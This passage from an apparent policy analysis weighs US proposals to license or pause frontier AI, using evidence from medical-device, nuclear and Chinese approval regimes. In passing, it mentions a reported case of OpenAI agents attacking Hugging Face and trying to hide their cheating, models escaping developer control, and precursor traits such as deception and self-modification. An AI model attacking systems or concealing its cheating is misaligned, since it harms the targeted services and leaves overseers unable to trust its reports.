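The 2023 framework called for an independent oversight body, with conflict-of-interest rules to limit regulatory capture and staff movement between the regulator and the companies. In June 2023 the executive director of CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, told the House Science Committee that Congress might need a new agency "to license AI software". The Sanders-Casar bill of September 2026 would pause advanced AI development until a new safety agency existed, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

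A new agency can hire specialists and concentrate on AI, but it starts without staff or laboratories. S. 2938 avoids some of this problem by using the Energy Department, which would have 90 days to set up the testing program. The bill calls for classified tests by people as skilled as sophisticated attackers, which suits the department because its national laboratories already do classified work on nuclear weapons. But the bill gives the department no new money.

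Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, put the same program in her own bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026) reports that she previewed the plan in December and released nearly 300 pages of draft text in March. Her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* includes the Energy Department program, the duty to take part and the ban on deployment before a developer complies. The office's March announcement, *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists the program but not the ban.

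The ban is still in the draft, according to *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. The foundation argues that the program duplicates the work of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which Blackburn's draft would also write into law. The center tests models with their developers' voluntary cooperation. The foundation prefers the center because it already works with the leading developers and is part of the government's standards agency. But the center would have to change a great deal to run a licensing system, because it depends on voluntary cooperation.

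The foundation's stronger objection is about security. Blackburn's draft, like S. 2938, would let the department request a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model. The foundation counts 159 successful intrusions at the department between 2010 and 2014, and cites a July 2025 breach at a plant that makes most of the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons.

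These incidents don't show that the department is less secure than the companies, whose security the foundation admits also falls short. But a second copy of the weights would give thieves another target. S. 2938 lets the department request the weights but doesn't require it to take a copy. A drafter could let officials test the model on the developer's premises and allow them to take the weights away only when a test can't be done there.

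The regulator's funding matters as much as the choice of agency. The House discussion draft would give the federal body that sets its AI standards $100 million a year, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Charter fees would fund Jayapal's authority, which would protect it from budget cuts but could make it reluctant to lose a company that paid them.

### Who has to prove what

Under a license, the developer normally has to prove that it meets the standard. *Frontier AI Regulation* describes a release license that the regulator would grant, and keep in force, only if the developer showed that it complied with a set of safety standards. If the evidence was unclear, the developer could not release the model.

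Anthropic's draft bill would instead require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and no other federal agency could suspend it. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* gives the standard as a foreseeable, imminent risk that the model will cause over $1 billion in damage or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. If the evidence was unclear, the model would stay on the market.

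The FRONTIER Act falls between these two designs. Developers would not need permission, but Crowell & Moring note that the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding "an imminent catastrophic risk".

The burden of proof matters most when tests are poor. In the earlier example, a model has a 2% chance of causing a $50 trillion catastrophe. If the developer had to show that the chance was below 0.1%, it would fail. If the government had to show that a catastrophe was more likely than not, the government would fail, and the public would bear the risk. Anthropic's draft requires proof of a risk, which is easier than proving that the harm will happen, so 2% might be enough. But neither Reuters nor Baker Botts gives a minimum probability. If the draft sets none, the judge would have to choose one.

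Officials who can refuse a license can also use that power against a company whose politics they dislike, or demand favors in return for approval. Having to convince a judge makes that harder, which is a good argument for making the government go to court. A licensing law could offer similar protection by requiring written reasons for a refusal and a fast appeal, while leaving the developer to prove that its model is safe.

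The law also needs a standard that a developer could meet. S. 2938 defines a "loss-of-control scenario" to include any case where a system behaves contrary to its instructions. A chatbot that writes 300 words when its user asked for 200 arguably qualifies. A definition this broad does little harm while the government is only collecting data for research, but it would fail as a licensing test because no current model always follows its instructions.

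Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, would have the government's standards agency write the test. Under the framework she released in October 2026, independent auditors would verify that developers met federal safeguards before releasing covered models, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. This is close to a license, except that an auditor would do much of the regulator's work. Anthropic's draft also relies on outside evaluators, and Reuters reports that developers could pay them if the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator hoping for repeat business would still have some reason to be lenient.

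### Deadlines and silence

A licensing law should give the regulator a deadline and specify what happens if the regulator misses it. Under American drug law, a company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, so a missed deadline keeps the drug off the market. Merger law instead lets companies complete a large merger after reporting it and waiting, usually for 30 days, unless the government asks for more information or goes to court.

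Suppose an AI law gave an agency 45 days to review a model, the period in an access rule that Senator Mark Warner has proposed, and the agency could review four models at once. If it received 12 applications on the same day and the agency's silence meant refusal, the last four developers would wait 135 days. If silence meant consent, eight models would go on sale without a completed review, and developers could benefit from applying all at once.

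If the agency misses its deadline to decide on a model in the most dangerous class, the application should count as refused, because a harmful release is harder to undo than a delay. The developer could then ask a court to order the agency to decide, but not to approve the model. For less dangerous models, treating a missed deadline as approval would keep a small agency from holding up the whole industry.

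The 2023 framework has no deadline. S. 2938 doesn't set one for completing a test or define when a developer has finished taking part in the program. A developer could argue that it complied by handing over the information. The department could reply that taking part lasts until the tests end, and that releasing the model earlier breaks the law. The ban on deployment also has no separate start date, so on a literal reading it could apply for up to 90 days before there was a program to join. Blackburn's outline would largely avoid that problem by delaying the whole act for 180 days.

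### Conditions, revocation and fines

The 2023 framework would make a license depend on risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. *Certified Safe* (2024), a design for regulation by approval, quotes Jason Matheny, the chief executive of the research organization RAND, telling the Senate that licensing should bring "certain guarantees of security" before developers deploy models. Security belongs near the top of the list of conditions, because a license gives little protection if someone can steal the model and run it without one.

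Incident reporting is harder to combine with a license. If a report can lead to a company losing its license, the company has a reason to avoid looking for incidents or to describe them as minor. Drafters can reduce this problem by setting heavier penalties for concealing an incident than for the incident itself.

Revoking a license that covers a whole company is a severe penalty. Under Jayapal's plan, a company could lose its charter for the worst conduct, according to Common Dreams in *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter*. But hospitals and banks that used the company's models would lose them too, so officials might hesitate to revoke the charter. Revoking permission for a single model is a more credible threat. Her plan would also let federal inspectors order an emergency shutdown, which is quicker.

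Fines have the opposite weakness. The minimum in S. 2938, $1 million a day, adds up to $365 million a year. That is 73% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, but less than 2% for one with $20 billion. The fine could be much higher because the bill sets no maximum, but the bill doesn't specify who would set the amount or how. A fine based on a percentage of revenue would affect large and small developers more evenly, though it would need a fixed minimum for laboratories that have no sales.

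Representative Ro Khanna plans to impose criminal penalties on employees who deploy unauthorized systems or disable safeguards, according to Crowell & Moring. A company can't treat an employee's prison sentence as a business expense. But the penalties would need to apply only to deliberate violations, or engineers would have a reason not to report honest mistakes.

### Openly released weights

Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can download, run and modify it. This lets outsiders study and build on the model without depending on one company. It also makes the release permanent. A regulator can order a company to switch off a model running on its own servers, but it can't recall thousands of downloaded copies.

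S. 2938 treats open release as deployment, so the developer would have to comply with the testing program first. A company that substantially modifies an openly released model for commercial use would also count as a developer. A startup adapting such a model could therefore face the same minimum fine as the laboratory that spent billions training it. The bill doesn't define "substantially", so a startup might not be able to tell whether its changes make it a developer.

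If models had to pass a safety test to get a license, open models would need a different test. Users can train an open model further to remove its refusals, so testers should judge it with its safeguards removed. Some models would fail that test even though they were safe enough to offer through a company's website. Exempting open models would avoid this, but a developer that expected to be denied a license could then publish the weights and escape the requirement.

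Foreign developers are the hardest case. Blackburn's draft would require them to name an agent in the United States to accept legal papers before deploying a product there. The Foundation for American Innovation supports this part of the bill because serving papers on a Chinese company through international channels is especially slow. An agent helps if the developer wants American customers or has American assets. If the developer only posts its model's weights online from abroad, Congress would have to regulate the American websites that host the files and the companies that run the model, but people could still download copies from elsewhere.

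## What licensing does to innovation and safety

No country requires a license for frontier models to reduce catastrophic risk, so nobody can directly measure what such a license would do. The nearest evidence comes from industries where companies need approval before they sell, mainly medical devices and nuclear power. China also requires approval for public chatbots, though mostly to control their content.

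### How long new devices wait

In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), Ariel Stern of Harvard Business School compared how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats pioneers, the first companies to bring a new kind of medical device to market, with how it treats the companies that follow them. Pioneers spent 34% longer in review, a difference of 7.2 months, which implies about 21 months for a follower and 28 for a pioneer. Stern estimated the cost of a delay that long at more than 7% of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

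Stern found that approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, but fell once the FDA published objective guidelines. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, an account of a talk Stern gave about the research, reports that after the FDA issued guidance on nine devices, later applicants got approval about 40% faster, saving 6.1 months. Nine devices is a small sample, and the FDA may have been getting better at reviewing them anyway.

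Small companies were less likely to be first with a new kind of device. The share of financially constrained companies was 25% to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers. The wait may have deterred them, but they may also have lacked the money to invent such a device.

A frontier developer would nearly always be a pioneer, since its newest model can do things that no regulator has tested before, so an AI regulator should publish its tests before it accepts applications. The seven-month figure doesn't apply to AI. Device makers lose by waiting partly because, as *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* explains, patent terms run from filing, so a longer review uses up more of the term. AI developers depend less on patents, but their models go out of date much faster. Stern measured delay, not injuries, so we can't tell from her results whether the extra months made devices safer.

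### What happened when the FDA relaxed its rules

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes. Companies usually need clinical evidence to get a Class III device approved, at an average cost of $75 million. For Class II, they normally have to show that the device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, a process that costs $24 million and takes ten months. Makers of Class I devices generally just register. The cost figures come from a survey of 204 mostly early-stage companies, which had some reason to overestimate.

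The FDA sometimes moves a type of medical device to a lower class with lighter rules. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) studied 12 types that moved from Class III to II and 56 that moved from II to I, and compared them with similar devices that stayed in their class. He measured the change in patents, new products and injuries after each move, then subtracted the change among the comparison devices. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, so the remaining difference is probably the effect of the lighter rules.

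| Outcome | Class III to II | Class II to I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents filed | Up 140% or more | Up 62%, on weaker evidence |
| New companies | Up 600% (FDA submissions) | Up 72% (patent filings) |
| Price of procedures using the device | No clear change | Down 32% |
| Hospitalizations | No consistent change, possibly up | Down 61% to 71% |

The 600% increase starts from a low base of 0.1 new companies a year for each type of device, so the number rose from one per decade to about seven. Still, the gains went mainly to newcomers. Submissions rose by about 850% among the companies with the least experience of FDA review and by about 50% among those with the most.

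The fall in injuries is more surprising. Rogers attributes it largely to lawsuits. Companies that had gone through Class II review could often use their compliance as a defense in court, and they lost that defense when the review ended. Safety improved most among large companies, which couldn't escape damages by going bankrupt. In 2015 the FDA deregulated another group of devices whose makers had already lost the defense, and Rogers found no improvement in their safety.

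These results give opponents of AI licensing only limited support, because they apply to established products that the FDA had already judged safe enough for lighter rules. Rogers estimates that moving a type of device from Class III to II stops adding risk once it has been on the market for about 30 years, and from II to I after about 63. Both estimates are rough because they come from straight lines fitted through scattered results, but a new frontier model has no such market record. Rogers also calls review before sale compelling for high-risk, groundbreaking products.

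Lawsuits also have less effect when the damage is very large. If a model caused the $50 trillion catastrophe in the earlier example, even the largest developer couldn't pay, so for that kind of harm every AI company is in the position of Rogers's small device makers.

Some evidence also supports requiring approval. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2015) compared medical device rules in the United States with those in the European Union, which required less testing. It estimated that American policy was close to optimal, weighing what patients learned from the tests against the harm from delay, and that Europe would gain from more testing. That conclusion depends on the paper's economic model. Taken with Rogers's work, it suggests strict review for new products and lighter rules as people gain experience with them. AI licensing could work the same way, requiring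 only registration for models no more capable than ones already in wide use for several years without serious harm.

### A reactor design that took six years

NuScale Power applied to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on 31 December 2016 to certify a small reactor design, according to the NRC's final rule. The technical review took just under 42 months, according to the Department of Energy's *NRC Approves First U.S. Small Modular Reactor Design*. The certification took effect on 21 February 2023, a little over six years after the application. *NRC Certifies First U.S. Small Modular Reactor Design* (2023) reports that this was only the seventh reactor design cleared for use in the United States.

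NuScale Power says it spent over $500 million and two million labor hours preparing the information for its application. Some of that probably went to engineering that any company would need to do before building a reactor, so the licensing itself cost less, but the two are hard to separate.

NuScale completed an application for a more powerful version on 31 December 2022, seven weeks before the certification of its first design took effect (NRC, *NuScale US460 Standard Design Approval Application Review*). The second review was faster. The commission approved the new version in May 2025 after reviewing it for less than two years, according to Clean Power Press (2025), which describes the basic safety design as unchanged.

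An AI regulator could save time in the same way by reusing evidence from a developer's previous model, as long as it checked what had changed. But a utility can keep building reactors to an approved design for decades, which spreads the cost of approval over many plants, while an AI developer may replace its model within months. A four-month review, about a tenth as long as NuScale's first, would use up much of a model's commercial life. The NuScale case also can't show how the review affected safety, because nobody knows what the company would have built without it.

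### What approval needs to work

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a license that depends on the results of required experiments. They doubt that a simple version would suit frontier AI because the product is hard to define, the possible harms are deeply uncertain, and several companies may share responsibility for one finished system. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues raise similar doubts about whether anyone could run a licensing system in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024). Together, the papers suggest that approval needs a measurable product, a test that predicts harm and a regulator competent to judge the results.

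An approved drug stays the same chemical, but developers often update AI models to fix bugs or adapt them to new conditions, and an update can change how dangerous a model is. If every update needs a new license, the regulator will soon have a backlog, and developers may put off security fixes. Letting all updates through without a new license means the original license will soon cover a model that nobody tested.

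The FDA can approve some changes to medical AI in advance. Under the "Predetermined Change Control Plans" that Guha and colleagues describe, a company specifies what it will change, and the original approval covers those changes. A company couldn't use such a plan to start treating a different group of patients. Experience with other devices supports some caution about updates. *Trading Safety for Innovation and Access*, a study of devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review, found that at least 4.6% to 6% would fail in ways that threatened death or serious harm. Complex cardiovascular devices and devices that were modified often and rapidly were the most likely to fail.

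For AI, a change plan could cover bug fixes and small adjustments. A developer that gave the model much more training or new tools, such as the ability to run code on other computers, would need a new review.

### China's approval system

China has required approval for many public generative AI services since August 2023, under interim measures from the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies. The process is officially called filing, but in practice it is licensing, because a company needs the national administration's acceptance before it opens a service to the public. The company sends a safety assessment and test results to its provincial cyberspace office, which checks them and passes the application to the national administration.

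A 2024 technical standard sets out the tests. The company writes at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the model's answers to a random sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it ought to answer. The 5% limit prevents a chatbot that refuses everything from passing. Companies that build an app on an approved model go through a simpler registration with their local office.

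By the end of 2024 the administration had accepted 302 services, 238 of them that year, and local offices had registered 105 apps. The total kept growing in 2025. So approval has not limited the market to a few large companies, although some applicants may have given up or failed. The administration publicly lists only the services it accepts, so outsiders can't calculate a refusal rate.

The system certainly delays some launches, but it is hard to say by how much. Baidu showed its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users in March 2023 and opened it to everyone on 31 August, about two weeks after the measures took effect, but the company was also improving the product in those months.

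China's experience shows that a government can set numerical pass marks and process hundreds of applications. It is weaker evidence about safety, because most of the 31 risks concern content, such as political speech, discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. A model could pass and still be good at breaking into computers. The measures also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public in China, so a developer can run a dangerous one internally without applying.

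### Capture and barriers to entry

Critics say that licensing protects the companies that already have licenses. Guha and colleagues cite a median cost of $1.1 billion to bring a new drug to market. They also cite research linking lobbying by doctors' groups to a higher chance that a state will require licenses in health care. Rogers's work on newcomers and Stern's on the shortage of small pioneers are consistent with this criticism.

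A high threshold would exempt startups that never train a frontier model, but those that grow enough to train one would need a license. If an AI license cost as much as Class III approval, $75 million, that would be 15% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million and less than 0.4% for one with $20 billion. Regulators could lower the cost by publishing their tests, letting applicants reuse evidence and charging fees that rise with revenue.

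Capture is harder to prevent, since the regulator will depend on the leading companies for expertise. Sam Altman's request for licensing looked to some people like an attempt at capture, but his later reversal suggests that large developers don't always expect a license to help them. Licensing can also benefit the public despite these drawbacks. Guha and colleagues report that service quality improved when states began licensing unregulated health care work, although other studies found smaller gains as requirements became stricter. Frontier AI has no licensing, so the first few requirements might produce most of the benefit.

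### Too few evaluators

Licensing does little good if the government can't judge the applications. The first phase of the NuScale reactor review alone took 115,000 hours, according to the company. To do that much work within a 45-day deadline, a regulator would need about 450 people working 40 hours a week. An AI review could be much shorter, because software can run many of the tests, but people would still have to design them and interpret the results.

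Guha and colleagues doubt that the government could hire and keep enough technical staff. They also expect the number of models that meet any licensing criteria to grow. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a short version of their argument, warns that setting up an agency and its standards would take months, if not years.

Agencies can build capacity, though. The FDA approved 64 medical devices with AI in 2018 and 221 in 2023. These devices have narrower purposes than a frontier model, so their approval doesn't show that an agency could judge GPT-4. Drug review also sped up after Congress let the FDA charge companies fees in 1992. The median review took 2.8 years from 1986 to 1992, and by 2018 the median for standard applications was 10.1 months. Guha and colleagues note research suggesting that some of that time was saved by accepting less evidence, so greater capacity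 may not explain all of the speedup.

Federal evaluators can already get some practice. The Hoover Institution describes a June 2026 executive order that lets frontier developers voluntarily share models with them. The order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance, so Congress would have to grant that power and fund its use.

### Weak tests

Crash tests work because engineers know roughly how cars crash. Guha and colleagues point out that general-purpose models are "taskless", since their developers don't build them for one use and can't list every use in advance. A model might pass every test and then cause a harm nobody had thought to test for. The license could even make things worse if customers took it as proof of safety.

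Good standards also take a long time to develop. American officials began researching automated fingerprint matching in 1967, and the first standard on fingerprint ridges came out in 1986. New York City tried to go faster by requiring bias audits of hiring software before auditors had agreed on how to do them. The law was due to take effect in January 2023, but the city delayed enforcement twice after receiving many comments and requests for clarification.

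An imperfect test can still be useful. In the earlier break-even example, catching half of the dangerous cases was enough to justify six months of testing. But the test must measure how much the model adds to what people could already do. Guha and colleagues compared ChatGPT's advice on making a pandemic pathogen with Wikipedia's and found the two substantially similar. That was a fair objection to the alarm of 2023, when some reports treated any answer from a chatbot as a new danger, but it doesn't show what later models can do.

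The best response to weak tests is to test first and license later. Guha and colleagues suggest starting with regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out products under a regulator's supervision before the full rules apply. *Certified Safe*, which supports approval for frontier AI, also lists steps a government should take before requiring it. Hawley and Blumenthal's current bill follows roughly this order. But a dangerous model might appear while the regulator is still learning, so Congress would need some emergency power in the meantime.

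### Open weights

Anyone can freely obtain the software for training a model, and often a description of its design. Guha and colleagues argue that smaller models keep catching up with larger ones and that developers abroad could ignore an American license. They add that governments had so much trouble tracking software exports that they turned to controlling hardware instead. They also warn that restricting open models would make it harder for outsiders to find flaws, as openness has long helped them do in cybersecurity.

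Licensing can't control copies of a model once anyone can download it, so its value depends on controlling the first release. If the most capable models come from a few companies that need American customers, licensing would delay when anyone can download an equally capable model. The delay helps only if people use the time, for instance to fix the software flaws that the model can find. Congress could preserve some outside scrutiny by requiring developers to give independent researchers access to models that fail the test for open release. Licensing would not bind foreign developers with no American customers.

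### Free speech

American courts are especially hostile to laws that make people get permission before they speak. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film-licensing procedure and held that a censor must act quickly, go to court to block a film and carry the burden of proof there. Courts have accepted that computer code can be speech, so a developer could argue that publishing model weights is like showing a film. A judge who agreed would probably strike down a licensing rule that required the developer to prove safety or counted an agency's silence as refusal.

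The government's best answer to a free-speech challenge is that a model performs tasks as well as expressing ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that a program for breaking DVD encryption was speech, but upheld an order against posting it online because the law targeted what the program did. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, to hold that a chatbot's output was protected speech.

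No American court has ruled on a license for an AI model, so the outcome of a legal challenge is uncertain. A license based only on dangerous capabilities, such as hacking into power stations, would have a reasonable chance of surviving. A license based on a chatbot's political answers, as China's is, would have almost no chance. To reduce the legal risk, drafters should include clear criteria, a short deadline for decisions and quick access to a court. They should also consider putting the burden of proof on the government when a developer wants to publish a model's weights.

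### Harm before release

A release license comes too late to prevent theft during training or accidents during internal use, so regulators also need an earlier check. The FDA, for example, begins to control drugs long before they go on sale. A company that wants to test a new drug in people must first send the agency its safety data and its plan. The company can normally start after 30 days unless the agency orders a hold. An AI law could use the same procedure before a developer gave a new model to all its staff or let it work unsupervised. The regulator would have to rely on less evidence at that stage, and the developer would have to stop and test when it would rather keep working.

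### A review as long as a lead

Epoch AI, a research organization, combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Between February 2024 and June 2026, the median model to top the index stayed there for about seven weeks. If a developer had to wait for a 45-day review and its closest rival didn't, a typical lead would shrink from 49 days to four.

That is a serious commercial cost for a company that charges more, or wins more customers, while its model is the best available. The cost is greatest for a company competing with foreign developers that need no license. If every leading developer faced the same review, each model would come out 45 days later but still lead for about seven weeks. The companies would lose some early revenue, but their ranking would stay the same.

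The comparison doesn't settle whether the review is worthwhile, because a developer's loss differs from the public's. When one company loses its lead, many of its customers buy from the next-best company and lose only the difference between the two models. The break-even rule counts that difference, not the developer's lost sales. How long a model would have stayed at the top of an index also doesn't affect how much 45 days of testing could lower the chance of catastrophe.

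## Drafting a pause: what stops, what triggers it and what ends it

A pause is initially simpler to run than a licensing system because there are no applications to judge. It becomes harder to run when someone has to decide whether it can end.

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, proposed two pause bills in 2026. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214, 2026) would halt data-center construction. He introduced it on 25 March and promoted it with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat. He wrote the second bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, with Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. It would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI.

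Sources disagree about when the second bill appeared. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* gives 3 September, but that day's announcement from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, called the legislation "forthcoming". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the sponsors unveiled the bill on 23 September. Five days later, Representative Ro Khanna, who supports the bill, said he would introduce his own, which Stan (2026) calls the Human Control Over AI Act in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*.

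| Proposal | What stops | What ends the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months pass |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| S. 4214 | Construction and upgrading of AI data centers | A later law that expressly ends it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (temporary part) | Development of systems trained with at least 10^25 operations | A new department has its staff and has set rules |
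| Khanna's plan | AI that improves itself without human input | Federal safeguards exist |

The findings in S. 4214 quote both the 2023 letter, which would have stopped work already under way, and the 2025 statement, which would stop something nobody has yet built. The letter includes a minimum length for the pause but no test for resuming work. The statement includes two tests but doesn't specify who would judge whether they are met.

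### Choosing what to stop

The simplest thing to pause is training above a compute threshold. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the Sanders-Casar bill would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. The European Union's AI Act also uses 10^25, but only to impose extra duties on developers. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example would reach that threshold in 12 days. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the pause would cover even models the size of GPT-4, which was released in 2023.

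Rising training efficiency would weaken this threshold too. At the threefold yearly rate used earlier, a developer could stay under 10^25 operations and still match a model trained today with 10^26 after about two years, or after 15 months at the sixfold rate. The statute would also have to count all the training a model has received. Otherwise a developer could stop just below the limit, release the model and deliver the rest of the training as an update.

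Khanna wants to stop AI systems from building better ones. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* describes his target as AI that can improve itself and modify its objectives without human input. Casar told reporters that his own bill also targets this process, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. This target is sensible because a system that speeds up its own development leaves people less time to notice a problem. But "without human input" is easy to evade. If an AI system designs its successor, writes the code and runs the training, a developer could have one employee click "approve" and argue that a human took part.

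Khanna also said in an interview, reported in IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*, that developers cannot build such a system yet. If he is right, his ban would restrict developers little today but much more as AI did more of the research. The developers with the most to lose would then have the strongest reason to keep a person nominally in charge.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a narrower pause. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that on 30 November he urged Congress to bar developers from using their latest models to train new ones for 60 to 90 days. The wait would apply to each new model, so nobody would have to decide when the danger had passed. With capabilities doubling every four months, they would grow by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7 during each wait. The rule would delay development by less than 60 to 90 days if developers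 could carry on with older models and human researchers. Congress would also have to define "train", since a model can help train another by writing code, creating practice data or grading its answers.

A pause could instead cover only release. This would be easier to enforce, because customers notice new products, but developers would keep training and using models internally. When the pause ended, the public might receive several generations of improvement at once. Anthropic's recent delays show how pausing release differs from pausing training. The company held back the release of one model and separately delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for another model by at least six weeks. Only the pretraining delay postpones the creation of a more capable model.

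### Stopping data centers

S. 4214 would limit the growth of computing power by pausing construction of new data centers. Noor reports in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* that the sponsors want to allow time for federal safeguards. The effect on AI would be gradual, since existing data centers would keep running. If a developer would otherwise have doubled its computing power in a year, a one-year pause would leave it with the amount it has now, which is half of what it had planned.

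The bill's best-known number is 20 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 16,000 American homes. But a smaller data center still counts if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill doesn't define. Any data center that can draw more than 20 megawatts also counts if it has liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers. A large supercomputer for weather forecasting could therefore qualify without ever running an AI model. Connected sites under common ownership count as one, which stops a company from splitting a large data center into several small ones.

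A 20-megawatt limit alone would be too high to stop frontier training. One of the 2023 chips uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers, networking and cooling, so a 20-megawatt site could hold about 14,000 of them and perform 10^26 operations in under three months. The bill covers smaller sites only through the phrase "at scale", which a drafter should replace with a number of chips or an amount of computation.

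The halt also covers "upgrading" existing data centers, but the bill doesn't define that term either. If installing newer chips counts, the bill would nearly freeze each site's computing power. If it doesn't, developers could keep adding capacity inside buildings they already own.

States, towns and counties can also impose moratoria on data centers, usually through their power over land use. A local moratorium stops permits in one place, but a company can often build in the next county instead. A statewide moratorium is harder to avoid, though AI companies can still serve customers in that state from data centers elsewhere. Residents who support these moratoria may be worried about noise, water use or higher electricity bills rather than superintelligence. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* cites a poll in which 53% of Americans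 were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental effects, up from 41% a year earlier.

Where state law allows it, voters can impose a moratorium through a ballot measure. Some states limit how far legislators can change a voter-approved measure, so the measure should include an end date. Local moratoriums and ballot measures can do little about the safety of models trained in existing data centers.

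### Testing the superintelligence ban on existing models

The Sanders-Casar bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until the new department was ready. After the pause, developers of other advanced AI would need federal approval. Whether a model counts as superintelligence therefore matters far more than whether it exceeds the compute threshold.

The definition changed within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar published with the first announcement, covered AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. The later press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covered AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains".

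The first version might have banned GPT-4, which could already write, translate and answer exam questions at least as well as many adults. The second is narrower but still doesn't specify which humans to compare the model with. Suppose testers gave a model 100 kinds of mental work, and it beat the average adult at 60 of them and the leading expert at 20. It would be illegal only if the comparison was with the average adult. The most capable models of 2026 could plausibly be legal or illegal, depending on the comparison and on how testers divided mental work into domains.

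The bill also covers any system that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. No existing model has shown that it can do this, and no laboratory could safely test for this ability directly. Regulators would have to infer it from smaller tests, such as whether a model can break into computers and copy itself.

How the bill treats "precursor" traits could matter even more. Roll Call reports that Casar highlighted a ban on systems with these traits, including the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design weapons. Stan instead describes self-modification as a warning sign listed in the section-by-section summary. The press release supports Casar's account, quoting him as saying that the bill would "immediately halt" such capabilities.

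If Casar is right, the ban could reach models that companies already sell. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, tried to hide their cheating. Most definitions of deception would cover that. If precursor traits instead trigger only closer monitoring, the same models could stay in use. Congress would need to settle which of these the law means before voting.

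### Starting the halt

Under both Sanders bills, the halt would begin on enactment. This avoids an argument over whether danger has arrived. But Congress debates bills in public for months, so a developer that expected a pause could start its largest training run early or rush to finish one.

S. 4214 would stop construction already under way, since work could not "commence or proceed". A developer can save a half-trained model and resume later, though idle chips cost money. The owner of a half-built data center would still have to pay for loans, contractors and a power connection, and might sue for compensation.

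In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month moratorium on building around Lake Tahoe didn't automatically entitle landowners to compensation. But the Court suggested that moratoria lasting more than a year should be viewed with special skepticism. S. 4214 sets no maximum length for its pause, so the pause would be harder to defend than the Tahoe moratorium was.

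A pause could instead start when a model crosses a danger threshold. Sanders's office quotes similar commitments by Meta and OpenAI to stop development if they can't operate their technology safely, and an earlier one by Anthropic to pause if its models outpace its safeguards. Congress could turn these promises into a legal duty, with an outside evaluator deciding when it applied. The duty would depend on tests catching the danger in time, and a developer might avoid running tests that could stop its work. An emergency order against a single developer works in a similar way.

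### Ending the halt

S. 4214 sets an unusually long list of conditions for resuming construction. Congress would first have to pass one or more laws ensuring that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before release
- workers share in AI's economic gains, with policies to prevent job losses
- new data centers don't raise consumers' electricity bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment
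- affected communities can approve or reject each data center
- new data centers get no government subsidies and create union jobs

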